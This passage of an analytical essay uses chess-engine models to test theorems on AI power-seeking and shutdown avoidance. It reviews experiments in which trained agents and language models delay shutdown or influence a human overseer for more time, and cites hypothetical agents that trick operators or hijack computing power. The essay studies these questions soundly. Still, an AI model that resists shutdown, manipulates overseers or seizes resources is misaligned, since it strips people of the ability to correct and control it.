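The results so far describe agents that always find the best action for their goal, and no chess program does that in every position. A current engine searches a tree of possible moves and replies, then uses an evaluation, usually a neural network trained on many games, to estimate how good the positions at the edge of the tree are. It works back from these estimates, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the highest resulting score. It can choose a bad move because the tree stops too soon or because the estimates are poor.

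### Retargetable decision procedures

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the power-seeking theorems to agents that make mistakes. It treats any way of making decisions as a function that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and returns the probability that the agent ends up in a given set of outcomes.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation turns every setting θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. In every orbit (the settings that permutations can produce from a given one), at least as many settings then favour B as favour A.

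A stronger version uses n permutations and gives a ratio. It has three conditions:

- Each of the n permutations turns any setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The permuted settings are all among those allowed.
- No two permutations ever produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

Each setting that favours A then has n settings of its own that favour B, so at least n times as many settings favour B.

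Suppose Pac-Man can end the game by meeting a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders make the ghost best and four make a fruit best, so a player that maximizes utility survives in twice as many orders as it dies in. A player that picks one of the three outcomes at random also meets the definition, because it is more likely to end with a fruit than with the ghost in every order. A player that always heads for the ghost does not meet the definition.

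Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items in a temple full of traps. They ask whether an agent will have left the first room after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. If there are 50 times as many, and the agent can reach whichever screen has the highest reward, then at least 50 times as many reward functions in each orbit favour leaving as staying.

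Real learning algorithms differ in how much of the game they can explore. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, stays in the first room whatever reward it gets for collecting items, so changing those rewards cannot retarget it to the rooms beyond. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms but stays in the first one because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two values then makes it leave to get the sword. The paper also lists an ending with both items, which beats the key alone if both values are positive, so the swap matters only if the agent fails to find that ending. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since people value an algorithm that they can direct to many tasks. Their analysis of the game is partly informal, and the evidence about DQN comes from earlier work.

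### Retuning a chess engine

Programmers who tune an engine usually change only its evaluation. The evaluation estimates the result, so changing it makes the engine better or worse at winning but doesn't change its goal. Engines also typically rank any checkmate above every estimate, and a quick checkmate above a slow one. In the example position, such an engine plays the knight to f7 whatever its evaluation settings are. Like the player that always heads for the ghost, it makes the same choice under every setting, so the theorem doesn't show that most settings lead it to continue the game.

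To retarget the engine, a programmer has to change the scores of finished games. Suppose the six final positions of the example get six different positive scores, and the engine doesn't care how long it takes to reach them. Its search uses Black's fixed reply, because an ordinary search would assume that Black opposes each new goal. Its evaluation gives Q, the position after Black takes the knight, a score of 0 in every case. The six scores can go to the final positions in 720 ways, which lead to the following moves:

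| What the search covers | Knight to f7 | Knight takes b7 | Knight to c6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's move and Black's reply | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| One more move by White | 120 | 120 | 480 |

The shallow engine is like DQN in the first room. It never continues, because its search doesn't reach the promotions and its estimate of Q doesn't reflect them. For the deeper engine, swapping the score of M1 with that of any of the four promotions changes a preference for f7 into a preference for c6. So n is 4, and the ratio of 480 to 120 is exactly the minimum the theorem guarantees.

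A good evaluation can replace the deeper search. Suppose programmers retrain the evaluation for each new set of scores, and its estimate of Q is always within 0.1 of the best promotion's score. The shallow engine then makes the same choices as the deeper one whenever the highest of the six scores exceeds the second highest by more than 0.1. An imperfect engine can therefore still show the full majority for continuing. But this is still a majority of permuted goals, so Thorstad's objection that designers do not choose goals by permutation applies here too.

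Stronger engines are thus easier to retarget, as Turner and Tadepalli expect, but only to other outcomes on the board. Whatever its settings, an engine outputs a legal move, which leads to another chess position. An outcome such as "the engine has claimed a second processor" therefore has probability 0 under every setting, and no permutation can make it the more likely one. DQN also has probability 0 of reaching the second room, but a better algorithm can find the actions that lead out of the first room because the game includes them, whereas better search or training can't add actions to chess.

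Retuning an engine can still affect what happens off the board. An owner may delete an engine that loses every game, so the probability of deletion depends on the settings. The definition of retargetability doesn't require the engine to know that it has an owner. But this gives the engine no tendency to survive. Most random rearrangements of its scores would presumably make it play badly, so if owners delete bad engines, most settings lead to deletion.

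### Goals that fit the training

Training limits the goals an agent could have, because the agent learns to behave in ways that earn reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only goals consistent with that training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in the states it visited during training.

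They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the training levels always have a coin at the far end. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training. In an earlier experiment they describe, the trained agent ignored a coin placed elsewhere and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the trained agent in a new situation, where one action certainly leads to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. They assume that:

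- the agent has learned a goal, which a reward function can represent, and acts optimally for it
- training picks this goal at random from the compatible set
- there are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative
- the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training
- the agent is sufficiently farsighted.

Here, an agent is farsighted if its discount rate is high enough that the discounted number of visits to a state it can reach from the new situation, and keep returning to, exceeds 1. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent reaches on its second step and never leaves gives 9 discounted visits. Shutdown gives only one, because in this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown once.

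If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurring state produces a goal that favours staying on. The swap affects only states the agent never visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal also fits the training. If there are n recurring states, at least n times as many compatible goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. They express this as a share of n/(n + 1), which is 80% for four states and 99% for 99 states.

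The argument that the new goal still fits the training works if nothing the agent could have done in training leads to the new situation. Without this condition, it can fail. Suppose γ is 0.9, shutdown has a reward of 5, and a state where the agent could stay from the next step onward has a reward of 0. The new situation is then worth 4.5 before the swap and 45 after it. If the agent could have gone there during training but instead did something worth 20, its behaviour was optimal for the first goal but not for the second, so the second goal is outside the compatible set.

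Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a paper on people's power to override AI systems, stresses that the result is analytic, not experimental. In Clark's view, it replaces one idealization, optimal play for a given reward, with another, a goal that fits the training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a related difficulty for informal arguments about self-preservation. An agent may have many goals, and some, such as respect for human preferences, could conflict with staying on. The agent might therefore not try to stay on, even if survival would help with one of its goals.

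### Why the shutdown choice never arises for a chess network

The theorem requires a situation in which the agent can choose whether to shut down, and an ordinary chess network's input cannot represent one. The input describes the pieces on the 64 squares, whose turn it is and perhaps some history, such as castling rights. The output is a score for the position or preferences among moves. If an operator reaches for the power switch while the board stays the same, the network receives the same numbers and produces the same output.

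The network can face an enormous number of chess positions that it never visited in training, but its only options in each are chess moves. Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion concerns situations of a kind this network can never face, so it does not apply to the network.

Adding the power switch to the model's states would not change this. The theorem assumes an optimal policy, which can choose one action when the operator is near the switch and another when the operator is away. The network cannot do so, because it receives the same input in both states.

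The theorem doesn't transfer to moves that end the game, either. In the chess model, an agent can keep returning only to final positions. If each final position gives its reward once, none counts for more than one discounted visit, and n is 0. If each gives its reward at every later step, the swap can fail because an immediate ending starts giving reward sooner, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.9.

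### Reward and what a trained system aims at

Turner has since warned against treating theorems about reward functions as theorems about trained systems. As he and Tadepalli explain in a footnote, he argued in 2022 that rewards change a network's parameters during training, which affects how it behaves in new situations, but do not ensure that it will try to maximize reward in those situations.

Even if most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that most agents trained on those functions will avoid it, because an agent may have learned habits that earned reward in training but have different effects in other situations.

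The warning doesn't undermine the retargeting theorem, which concerns how behaviour changes when the reward changes and doesn't require the agent to have a goal. But applying the theorem requires showing that a given training process is retargetable, which is much harder than showing it for a perfect maximizer. Krakovna and Kramar address part of the warning by allowing the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but they still assume that the agent learns a goal. Clark applies the warning to both their result and the earlier theorems, and adds that whether the most advanced AI systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable is an open question.

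The warning matters less for a chess engine that uses search. Its programmers wrote the rule that selects the highest-scoring move, so training affects how accurate the scores are but not whether the engine uses them to choose moves. The warning matters more for a network that picks moves without search. What it learned in training might lead to bad moves in an unfamiliar position, but its output would still be a chess move.

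### When acceptance of shutdown survives a change of setting

An agent that accepts shutdown in testing might stop doing so in slightly different conditions. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study when this can happen in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They label some states as safe, where the agent has shut down or otherwise handed over control and cannot leave. They prove that if every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state in an average of at most N steps, then in a sufficiently similar Markov decision process, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in an average of at most N + 1 steps. Two states count as similar if they have similar rewards and the same actions lead from them to similar states.

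The theorem requires that no unsafe state closely resemble a safe one. Otherwise an agent can "play dead" by moving to a state that has almost the same reward and prospects as shutdown but from which it can eventually escape. Gunter and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change to an MDP can add such a state, after which nearly optimal policies never shut down.

Chess has a simple version of this problem if finished games count as the safe states. Suppose draws and unfinished positions are all worth 0. Under the real rules, the game ends as soon as only the two kings are left. If a modeller drops that rule and the other automatic draws for positions with only two kings, the kings can keep moving forever. The rewards and prospects are the same as in a finished draw, so the distance between the two versions of chess is 0, even though the game never ends in one of them.

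Gunter and colleagues mention chess as a setting in which nearly optimal play may be achievable. If finished games again count as the safe states, chess under its real rules easily meets their definition of safety, because every game ends within 8,849 moves by White. Meeting the definition in this way has nothing to do with how a program responds to being switched off.

The theorem compares MDPs that have the same list of actions, so it gives no assurance about an engine that someone connects to the computer's operating system. Gunter and colleagues also acknowledge that the permitted changes may be extremely small, and that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first. Their definition would even count an agent as safe if it had only a small chance of shutting down at every step.

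### Trained agents in gridworlds

Researchers have measured how small trained agents respond to shutdown, mostly in gridworlds, which are simple games played on a grid of squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks to collect coins on grids of up to 5 × 5 squares. Each episode ends in shutdown after a fixed number of steps, but every grid contains a button that delays shutdown. The team used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train the agents on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others.

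The default agents received the value of the coins they collected as reward. Other agents received a reward called DReST, which shrinks if the agent keeps choosing episodes of the same length. The team measured "neutrality", which is 0 if an agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coin value the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

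| Agents | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

A neutrality of 0 shows that the default agents settled on one length in each grid. That length could have been the shorter one, so the result doesn't show that they avoided shutdown.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with simpler agents that used no neural networks. In its main example, an episode lasts four steps, and pressing a button adds four more. An agent can get a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or one worth 3 if it presses the button. The default agents pressed it nearly every time (their average neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to about 97% of episodes), while agents trained with DReST pressed it about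 half the time.

An agent's behavior depends on its learning algorithm as well as its incentives. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which agents trained with the A2C algorithm learned to resist shutdown, while agents trained with Rainbow in the same gridworld allowed it. A theorem based only on the reward and the environment cannot explain that difference.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, used a test in which ignoring shutdown and always welcoming it are both wrong. To reach a target, the agent has to cross a tile that may trigger shutdown. Some tiles represent an authorised shutdown channel and others an unauthorised one, and the agent can press a button to disable each kind. It should disable only the unauthorised kind, but agents almost never did this after standard training. Neither rewards for accepting shutdown, small or large, nor a built-in rule that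 made the agent accept authorised requests helped. Hudson's method, which usually worked, scores each action as if the agent could refuse shutdown without penalty, then adds a small bonus for accepting. The other methods didn't always fail because the agent avoided shutdown, since an agent rewarded for shutting down may go out of its way to trigger it.

Cullen and colleagues described a gridworld in text to a small language model and gave it the option of influencing a human overseer to gain more time. Models with default training took this option in 91% of cases, and models with DReST training took it in 47%. In a June 2026 post on the same project, *Towards shutdownable agents*, the team described tests of two larger models on problems where delaying shutdown always raised the expected score. DReST training reduced the average probability of delaying shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B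 and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Clark also cites POWERplay, a 2022 software toolkit from the company Gladstone AI that measures power-seeking incentives in gridworlds. These measurements are more like the POWER calculations for the example position than a record of what trained agents do. The coin and tile experiments record behaviour, but the agents in each were trained on a narrow type of reward, so the experiments don't test a claim about most reward functions.

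In the gridworlds, the designers also made shutdown and the means of avoiding it part of the game. Cullen and colleagues' network receives 250 numbers as input, including 50 for the delay button and 50 for the time left. The agent can walk to the button to delay shutdown. When shutdown comes, the episode ends and the training program starts another. These agents are therefore game-bounded, and their "shutdown" resembles a final position in chess more than a power cut. Thornley and colleagues' default agents are good evidence that trained agents will prolong a game when a longer game gives more reward.

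## Adding an off switch, further games and shared resources

The gridworld agents could delay shutdown because their designers had put a button on the grid. Chess has no such button, so any prediction about shutdown has to come from something the modeller adds. Unlike an ordinary chess program, Omohundro's robot has a plug it can protect, a goal that counts future games, limited computing power, and neighbours whose computers it can use. Adding these features to the chess model separately shows which of them produces which prediction.

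### A switch that the agent cannot affect

Suppose an operator may switch the machine off at any step, with probability p, whatever is happening on the board. The model then needs one more terminal state, "off". After n steps the machine is still running with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a position that a plan would reach at step n now contributes

γⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ × its reward.

Any reward in the off state adds the same amount to every plan that reaches step n, so the plans rank as they would with no off switch and a discount rate of γ(1 − p).

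The switch only makes the agent discount future rewards slightly more. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the effective discount rate is 0.891. In the example position, continuing with the knight move to c6 is then optimal for 61.1% of random goals instead of 66.1%. A program whose goal is to win has a reason to give checkmate at once, since the operator might interrupt a longer plan. It does not resist shutdown, because none of its actions make shutdown less likely.

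### An action that blocks the switch

Turner gives a small example in which the agent does have a choice, using an 11-state grid from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent can reach every state and stay there, but there is one state it can never leave, which Turner treats as shutdown. The rewards are independent and random, and γ is near 1, so the agent goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. Shutdown is best for only 1 random goal in 11, and adding more states where the agent can stay brings that fraction closer to zero.

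The figure depends on shutdown being a single state, as one would expect from Thorstad's Dreamland objection. If the modeller counted ten ways of being off as separate states, some form of shutdown would be best for 10 goals in 20.

For shutdown avoidance to arise in chess, the operator must threaten shutdown and the program must be able to prevent it. Suppose the operator is about to switch the machine off before White's first move in the example position, and the program can block the switch as well as make chess moves. Doing nothing leads to the off state, while blocking leads to a game with six reachable final positions. With random goals and γ near 1, shutdown is best for 1 goal in 7.

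Here a program designed to win blocks the off switch, as it would under most random goals, because a win is worth 1 and shutdown is presumably worth 0.

Whether the program blocks the off switch depends on the score its designers give to shutdown. If a loss scores −1 and shutdown scores 0, a program playing White that is certain to lose would leave the switch alone, or press it if it could. A program whose goal is the result of the current game also gains nothing by blocking the switch if the operator always waits until the game is over to use it.

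### A goal that counts later games

The goal of Omohundro's robot is to win as many games as possible, so a shutdown between games reduces the number it can expect to win. Suppose the program wins 60% of its games and can play at most 100. After each game, the operator switches it off for good with probability 0.1. The program can block the switch permanently at the start, but doing so takes so long that it forfeits the first game.

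If it leaves the switch alone, it plays the first game for certain, the second with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81, and so on. Its expected number of wins is

0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹⁹) = 6 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰),

which is just under 6. If it blocks the switch, it plays the other 99 games and expects 0.6 × 99 = 59.4 wins. A program that counts only the current game compares 0.6 expected wins with 0, and leaves the switch alone.

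| Games in the series | Expected wins if it leaves the switch alone | Expected wins if it blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.46 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 5.27 | 11.40 |
| 100 | 6.00 | 59.40 |

Blocking becomes worthwhile once the series is six games long. Playing a game before blocking has no advantage, because the operator may act after that first game. In a series of 100, this plan yields 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 98 = 53.5 expected wins.

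Discounting can remove the incentive to block the switch. If each game counts d times as much as the one before it, the program blocks the switch only when d is above about 0.76. However, a small risk of shutdown is enough to create the incentive. Without discounting, a program with 100 games ahead of it would give up one of them to remove a shutdown risk of about 1 in 5,000 per game.

The program's strength doesn't affect the choice. The 60% appears on both sides of the comparison, so a program that wins one game in a hundred would make the same decision. The goal doesn't have to be winning, either. A program designed to get as many draws as possible would face the same trade-off, and one designed to get as many losses as possible would give up even less by blocking, since a forfeit counts as a loss. This is convergence in Bostrom's sense, but only among goals that require further games.

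Adding the later games without the blocking action would give the program an expected total of 6 wins and no way to improve it. Clark makes the general point that, for any goal that requires the agent to keep running for some time, an early shutdown lowers what the agent can expect to achieve. This gives the agent an incentive if some action reduces the risk without sacrificing too much. If no such action exists, the agent has only what Clark calls a regret. Clark uses the same point to answer Gallow, who found no general bias towards survival among randomly chosen desires. The reason to survive comes from the particular goal's need for more time, so it does not depend on how desires are distributed. The chess figures support Clark's answer but also show how narrow it is, since a goal that ends with the current game provides no such reason once the game is over.

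### Computing power for a program that has to think

In the resource model, a perfect player had no reason to acquire another processor because it could already find the best move. That reasoning doesn't apply to a program that has to search for its moves.

In the example position, when the shallow engine described earlier searches one move further and finds the four promotions, it reaches a better final position in two thirds of the possible arrangements of scores and a worse one in none. With independent uniform scores, its average result rises from 2/3 to 6/7. In Tarsney's terms, the preference for more computing power, which is only weakly convergent for a perfect player, becomes strictly convergent if the engine gives up nothing to get the extra power.

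Searching deeper doesn't help a program whose goal is to win in this position, since even the shallow search finds the checkmate on f7. If the knight could not go there, the shallow search would find a stalemate on b7, worth 0, and an unfinished game that it also estimates at 0. If it chose between them at random, it would win half the time, whereas the deeper search would always win.

The engine can benefit from planning for a deeper search without predicting which move that search will find. It only needs a record of earlier games in which deeper searches won more often. An agent that uses such a record to decide how much to think can value computing power for a reason that the resource model could not represent.

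Time on the chess clock is a resource of this kind inside the game. Suppose a program has ten seconds left for two moves, an obvious one and then a difficult one. If it gets the difficult move right 60% of the time with five seconds and 80% with nine, it should make the obvious move after one second. Saving time helps a player whether it wants a win, a draw or some unusual final position. Time is therefore a better candidate than material for a convergent goal of a game-bounded agent, provided the modeller adds the clock to the state.

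A processor in the machine room is different because the program needs an action that reaches it. Suppose such an action exists, and a second processor raises the chance of winning a game from 60% to 65%. If the program must forfeit a game to claim the processor, doing so increases its expected number of wins only in a series of more than 13 games. In a series of 100, that number rises from 60 to 64.35. But if the program can claim the processor without losing a game, doing so improves its chance of winning even when only the current game counts. Limiting the program's goal to one game can remove its reason to guard the switch between games, but not this reason to claim the processor.

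Clark quotes the 2021 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* on a chess machine that blackmails its opponent and hijacks extra computing power. The textbook calls such behaviour "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective", but this is true only if the machine can also act outside the game.

### Opponents and others who need the same resources

None of the additions so far involves harming anyone else. Chess already has a second party, the opponent, and researchers have extended POWER to several agents.

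Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, defined a player's POWER as the best expected reward the player could get against the others' fixed strategies, averaged over the player's possible goals. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, so in chess the choice has to be a complete plan for the game. The main theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In these games, the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only if everyone is already playing a best reply for every goal they might have.

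This holds because a player's best reply to the others' strategies earns at least as much as the player's current strategy. The rewards from the current strategies add up to c, so the POWERs add up to at least c.

In chess, with 1 for a win and 1/2 for a draw, c is 1. If two beginners play so badly that each could win by switching to a suitable plan while the other carried on as before, each has a POWER of 1, and the total is 2. If they improve until neither can exploit the other, the total falls to 1. Stavrianos calls this scarcity of power, and suspects that it does not arise when all players have the same rewards. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats the two cases as extremes and conjectures a general relationship between how well the players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

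As a chess player's opponent improves, the player loses only the ability to get a good result in the game. The theorem does not apply to the player's money or computer, which are outside the model. In chess, the stronger player does gain power as the other loses it, but this is not evidence that a chess program would take anything from its opponent outside the game.

Grid simulations come closer to a conflict over something shared. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) placed two agents with unrelated random goals in a maze with 31 cells. Agent H, representing a person, first learned its policies as if it were alone. Agent A, representing a powerful AI system, then learned the best policies against H's fixed policies. The researchers calculated each agent's POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two agents' values. A negative correlation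 means that positions that give one agent high POWER tend to give the other low POWER.

| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Farsighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can occupy the same cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot occupy the same cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When the agents can't share a cell, space in the maze becomes a resource that only one of them can use at a time. This rule slightly weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when they were adjacent and so did better at a distance. It worsened the conflict between farsighted agents. A had the most POWER where it could soon trap H in a dead-end corridor, an effect that Harris and simonsdsuo noticed only when γ was above about 0.9.

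The correlations are negative even when the agents can walk through each other. This is possible because each agent's reward depends on where both of them are, so A can lower H's reward just by moving. H also cannot adapt, because its policies are frozen before A learns. Neither feature fits a chess program and its operator very well, since the program's reward does not depend on where the operator stands, and the operator can respond to what the program does.

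For a simpler case, suppose a weather office uses the machine room's spare processor for its forecasts. A chess program that can claim the processor, and wins more often with it, takes it and leaves the office with worse forecasts. The program's goal does not include forecasts, and its gain does not come from the office's loss. If there were two spare processors and the program could use only one, it would do the office no harm. An agent therefore takes resources from others only when the resources are useful to it, in short supply, and obtainable through one of its actions.

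### A test using causal diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check such cases without calculating an optimal policy. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what directly affects what. One node represents the agent's decision, one or more represent its utility, and the rest represent features of the environment. The paper's theorems cover a single decision, but choosing a policy for a whole MDP can count as one decision.

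Their central concept for this purpose is an *instrumental control incentive*. To find out whether an agent has such an incentive for some feature X, one imagines that the agent could choose its influence on X separately from its influence on everything else. If that choice would change its expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits this incentive exactly when it contains a path of arrows

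decision → … → X → … → utility.

The incentive can arise only if such a path exists. When one does, some choice of numbers produces the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. In the series of games, for example, the path through the switch exists with either five or six games, but blocking the switch benefits the agent only with six.

| What the agent might control | Can its decision affect it? | Can it affect the goal? | Is the incentive possible? |
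|---|---|---|---|
| The position on the board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A switch out of reach, if later games count | No | Yes | No |
| A switch within reach that the operator uses only after the game, if only this game counts | Yes | No | No |
| A switch within reach, if later games count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A processor within reach of a perfect player | Yes | No | No |
| A processor within reach of a program that has to search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
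| The weather office's forecasts | Yes | No | No |

The out-of-reach switch has what Everitt and colleagues call value of control, because the agent would benefit if it could set the switch. This corresponds to Clark's regret. Spoiling the forecasts is a side effect. Every optimal policy may spoil them, but the agent has no incentive to do so, because it does not help the agent win. The lack of an incentive therefore does not guarantee the weather office's safety.

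*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) extends the approach to intentions. An agent can intend to cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, which is also the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive.

The test also clarifies the earlier example of an owner who buys a faster computer after seeing a brilliant game. If only the current game counts, the new computer arrives too late to matter, and no path to the goal runs through the owner. If later games count, there is such a path, and it begins with ordinary chess moves. Training that rewarded the total over a series of games could therefore favour impressive moves, even in a program that cannot represent the owner, because more reward would tend to follow them. Something outside the game can thus influence a program's moves even when the program has no new actions.

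Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams do not measure how strong an incentive is, and that drawing them requires knowing the causal relationships. These are easy to identify for chess and a known off switch, but much harder to identify when nobody is sure what an agent's actions can affect.

### A short-term goal in a sealed room

An incentive requires a complete path, so a designer can remove the incentive by breaking the path at its start or its end. For an ordinary chess program, the path breaks at the start because none of the program's actions reach the machine room. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) break the path at its end, for an agent that may understand the outside world well.

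Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room. It maximizes its reward for the current episode only. No information can leave while the door is closed, and opening the door ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. The agent can influence the outside world through what the operator does after leaving, but by then it has received all the reward it maximizes. With one chess game per episode, its choice in the series example would be between 0.6 expected wins and 0, so it would leave the switch alone. A processor outside the room would not help it either, because it could not obtain the processor before the game ended.

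The argument does not cover what happens inside the room. The agent gets no further reward once the door opens, so it has a reason to keep the operator there for the full episode. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may seek power, but only within the box.

A further difficulty is that BoMAI has to learn how its world works. It could model its reward as whatever the operator enters or as whatever the computer's memory contains, and both models fit all of its experience if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the memory model might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, to change the stored reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, in general, a reassuring causal diagram does not prove that an agent will behave well, because the agent's own model of the world must also lack the dangerous path.

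They address this by penalizing models for the memory they need during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the penalty grows, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually uses only models in which its rewards do not depend on outside events that its actions in that episode caused.

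The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, and that every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous path needs more memory than the true one. To support the second assumption, Cohen and colleagues report that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard. They present this as a proof of concept, but it is weak evidence for a claim about every sufficiently accurate model. The guarantee holds only eventually, so it does not protect anyone during the early episodes. The algorithm also requires far too much computation to run.

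*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes BoMAI as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. An ordinary chess program is also an exception and needs none of these assumptions, but it can only play chess. BoMAI is meant to learn any task at least as well as a human mentor, so its designers have to rely on the room and on the agent's beliefs about it.

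### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

Another approach leaves the switch within the agent's reach but changes how the agent learns from interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

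Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. During an interruption, the agent follows a policy the designers chose, such as standing still. Learning is *safely interruptible* if the agent still ends up with the policy that would be best without further interruptions.

Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, even if an interruption forces it to do something else. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under their assumptions, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, it updates its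 estimates with an action its own policy would have chosen.

The series of games illustrates the difference if an interruption makes the program sit out the rest of the series, after which a new one begins. A Sarsa-type learner would come to value leaving the switch alone at about 6 wins and blocking it at 59.4, so it would learn to block. A learner of the Q-learning type would ignore future interruptions and value leaving the switch alone at the full 60 wins. It would not block, but only by a margin of 0.6 of a win, which comes entirely from the game that blocking forfeits. Without that forfeit, both options would be worth 60 wins, and the learner would have no reason to prefer either.

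The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa require a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Permanent shutdown violates this condition because no action leads back from the off state, though a series of games that restarts can satisfy it. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, which is infeasible for chess in practice, and interruptions must be rare enough at first to allow this exploration. Orseau and Armstrong extend the idea beyond small MDPs with a weaker result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, but nobody could build that agent.

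"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether its approach works for methods that adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an operator switching the machine off at 2 a.m. every night. An agent that learns as if no one will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for such a shutdown. A chess program of this kind might start a long game at 1:55 a.m. instead of postponing it until morning.

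## Comparing the predictions with what game programs do

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design, and for a time its users complained that it dragged out games it had already won. The theorems can't explain this behaviour, though it resembles their prediction that most reward functions favour prolonging a game. They count how many goals favour a longer game, while Leela has only the goal of winning. Leela would have an incentive to prolong a game if doing so served that goal better. But a longer game might also serve the goal exactly as well as a short one, or a programmer might have added a rule about length. Identifying the cause requires looking at how the program scores its moves.

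### Won games that dragged on

In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user of Leela's version 0.24.1 reported that it crushed Stockfish 11, another top engine, in the middlegame but then gave away pieces for nothing in winning endgames. To the user, this looked like torturing the losing side. Leela played well again, and won, only when the 50-move rule was about to turn the win into a draw.

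One user's impression is weak evidence, but the developers knew about the problem. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) describes a new network output, the moves-left head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would make the search take shorter routes to a win and reduce what they called "shuffling".

This probably happens because, without discounting, a slow win scores the same as a quick one for an AlphaZero-style program, even if the program gives away a spare rook on the way. When several moves lead to a certain win, small errors in the network's estimates or details of the search can determine which one the program plays. As the 50-move limit approaches, the moves no longer score the same, because more shuffling leads to a draw.

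The sacrifices are also evidence against an actual preference for long games. A capture resets the 50-move counter, so a program maximizing the length of the game would delay each capture until the counter had almost run out. Leela reportedly did not do this, nor did it keep its pieces, as a program preserving its options would.

A contributor to another thread, *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly*, argued that if early wins mattered, chess would award 1 point for a win in 100 moves, 1.1 for a win in 90 and 1.2 for a win in 80, and Leela would learn to give checkmate sooner. Like a discount rate, such a scale would make earlier wins worth more.

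AlphaZero's games provide much better evidence of this indifference. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers trained the program on classical chess and nine variants, then had it play 10,000 games against itself under each set of rules, at about one second per move. The paper notes that AlphaZero was trained without discounting and so would not play the fastest win. Two of the variants show how it played instead.

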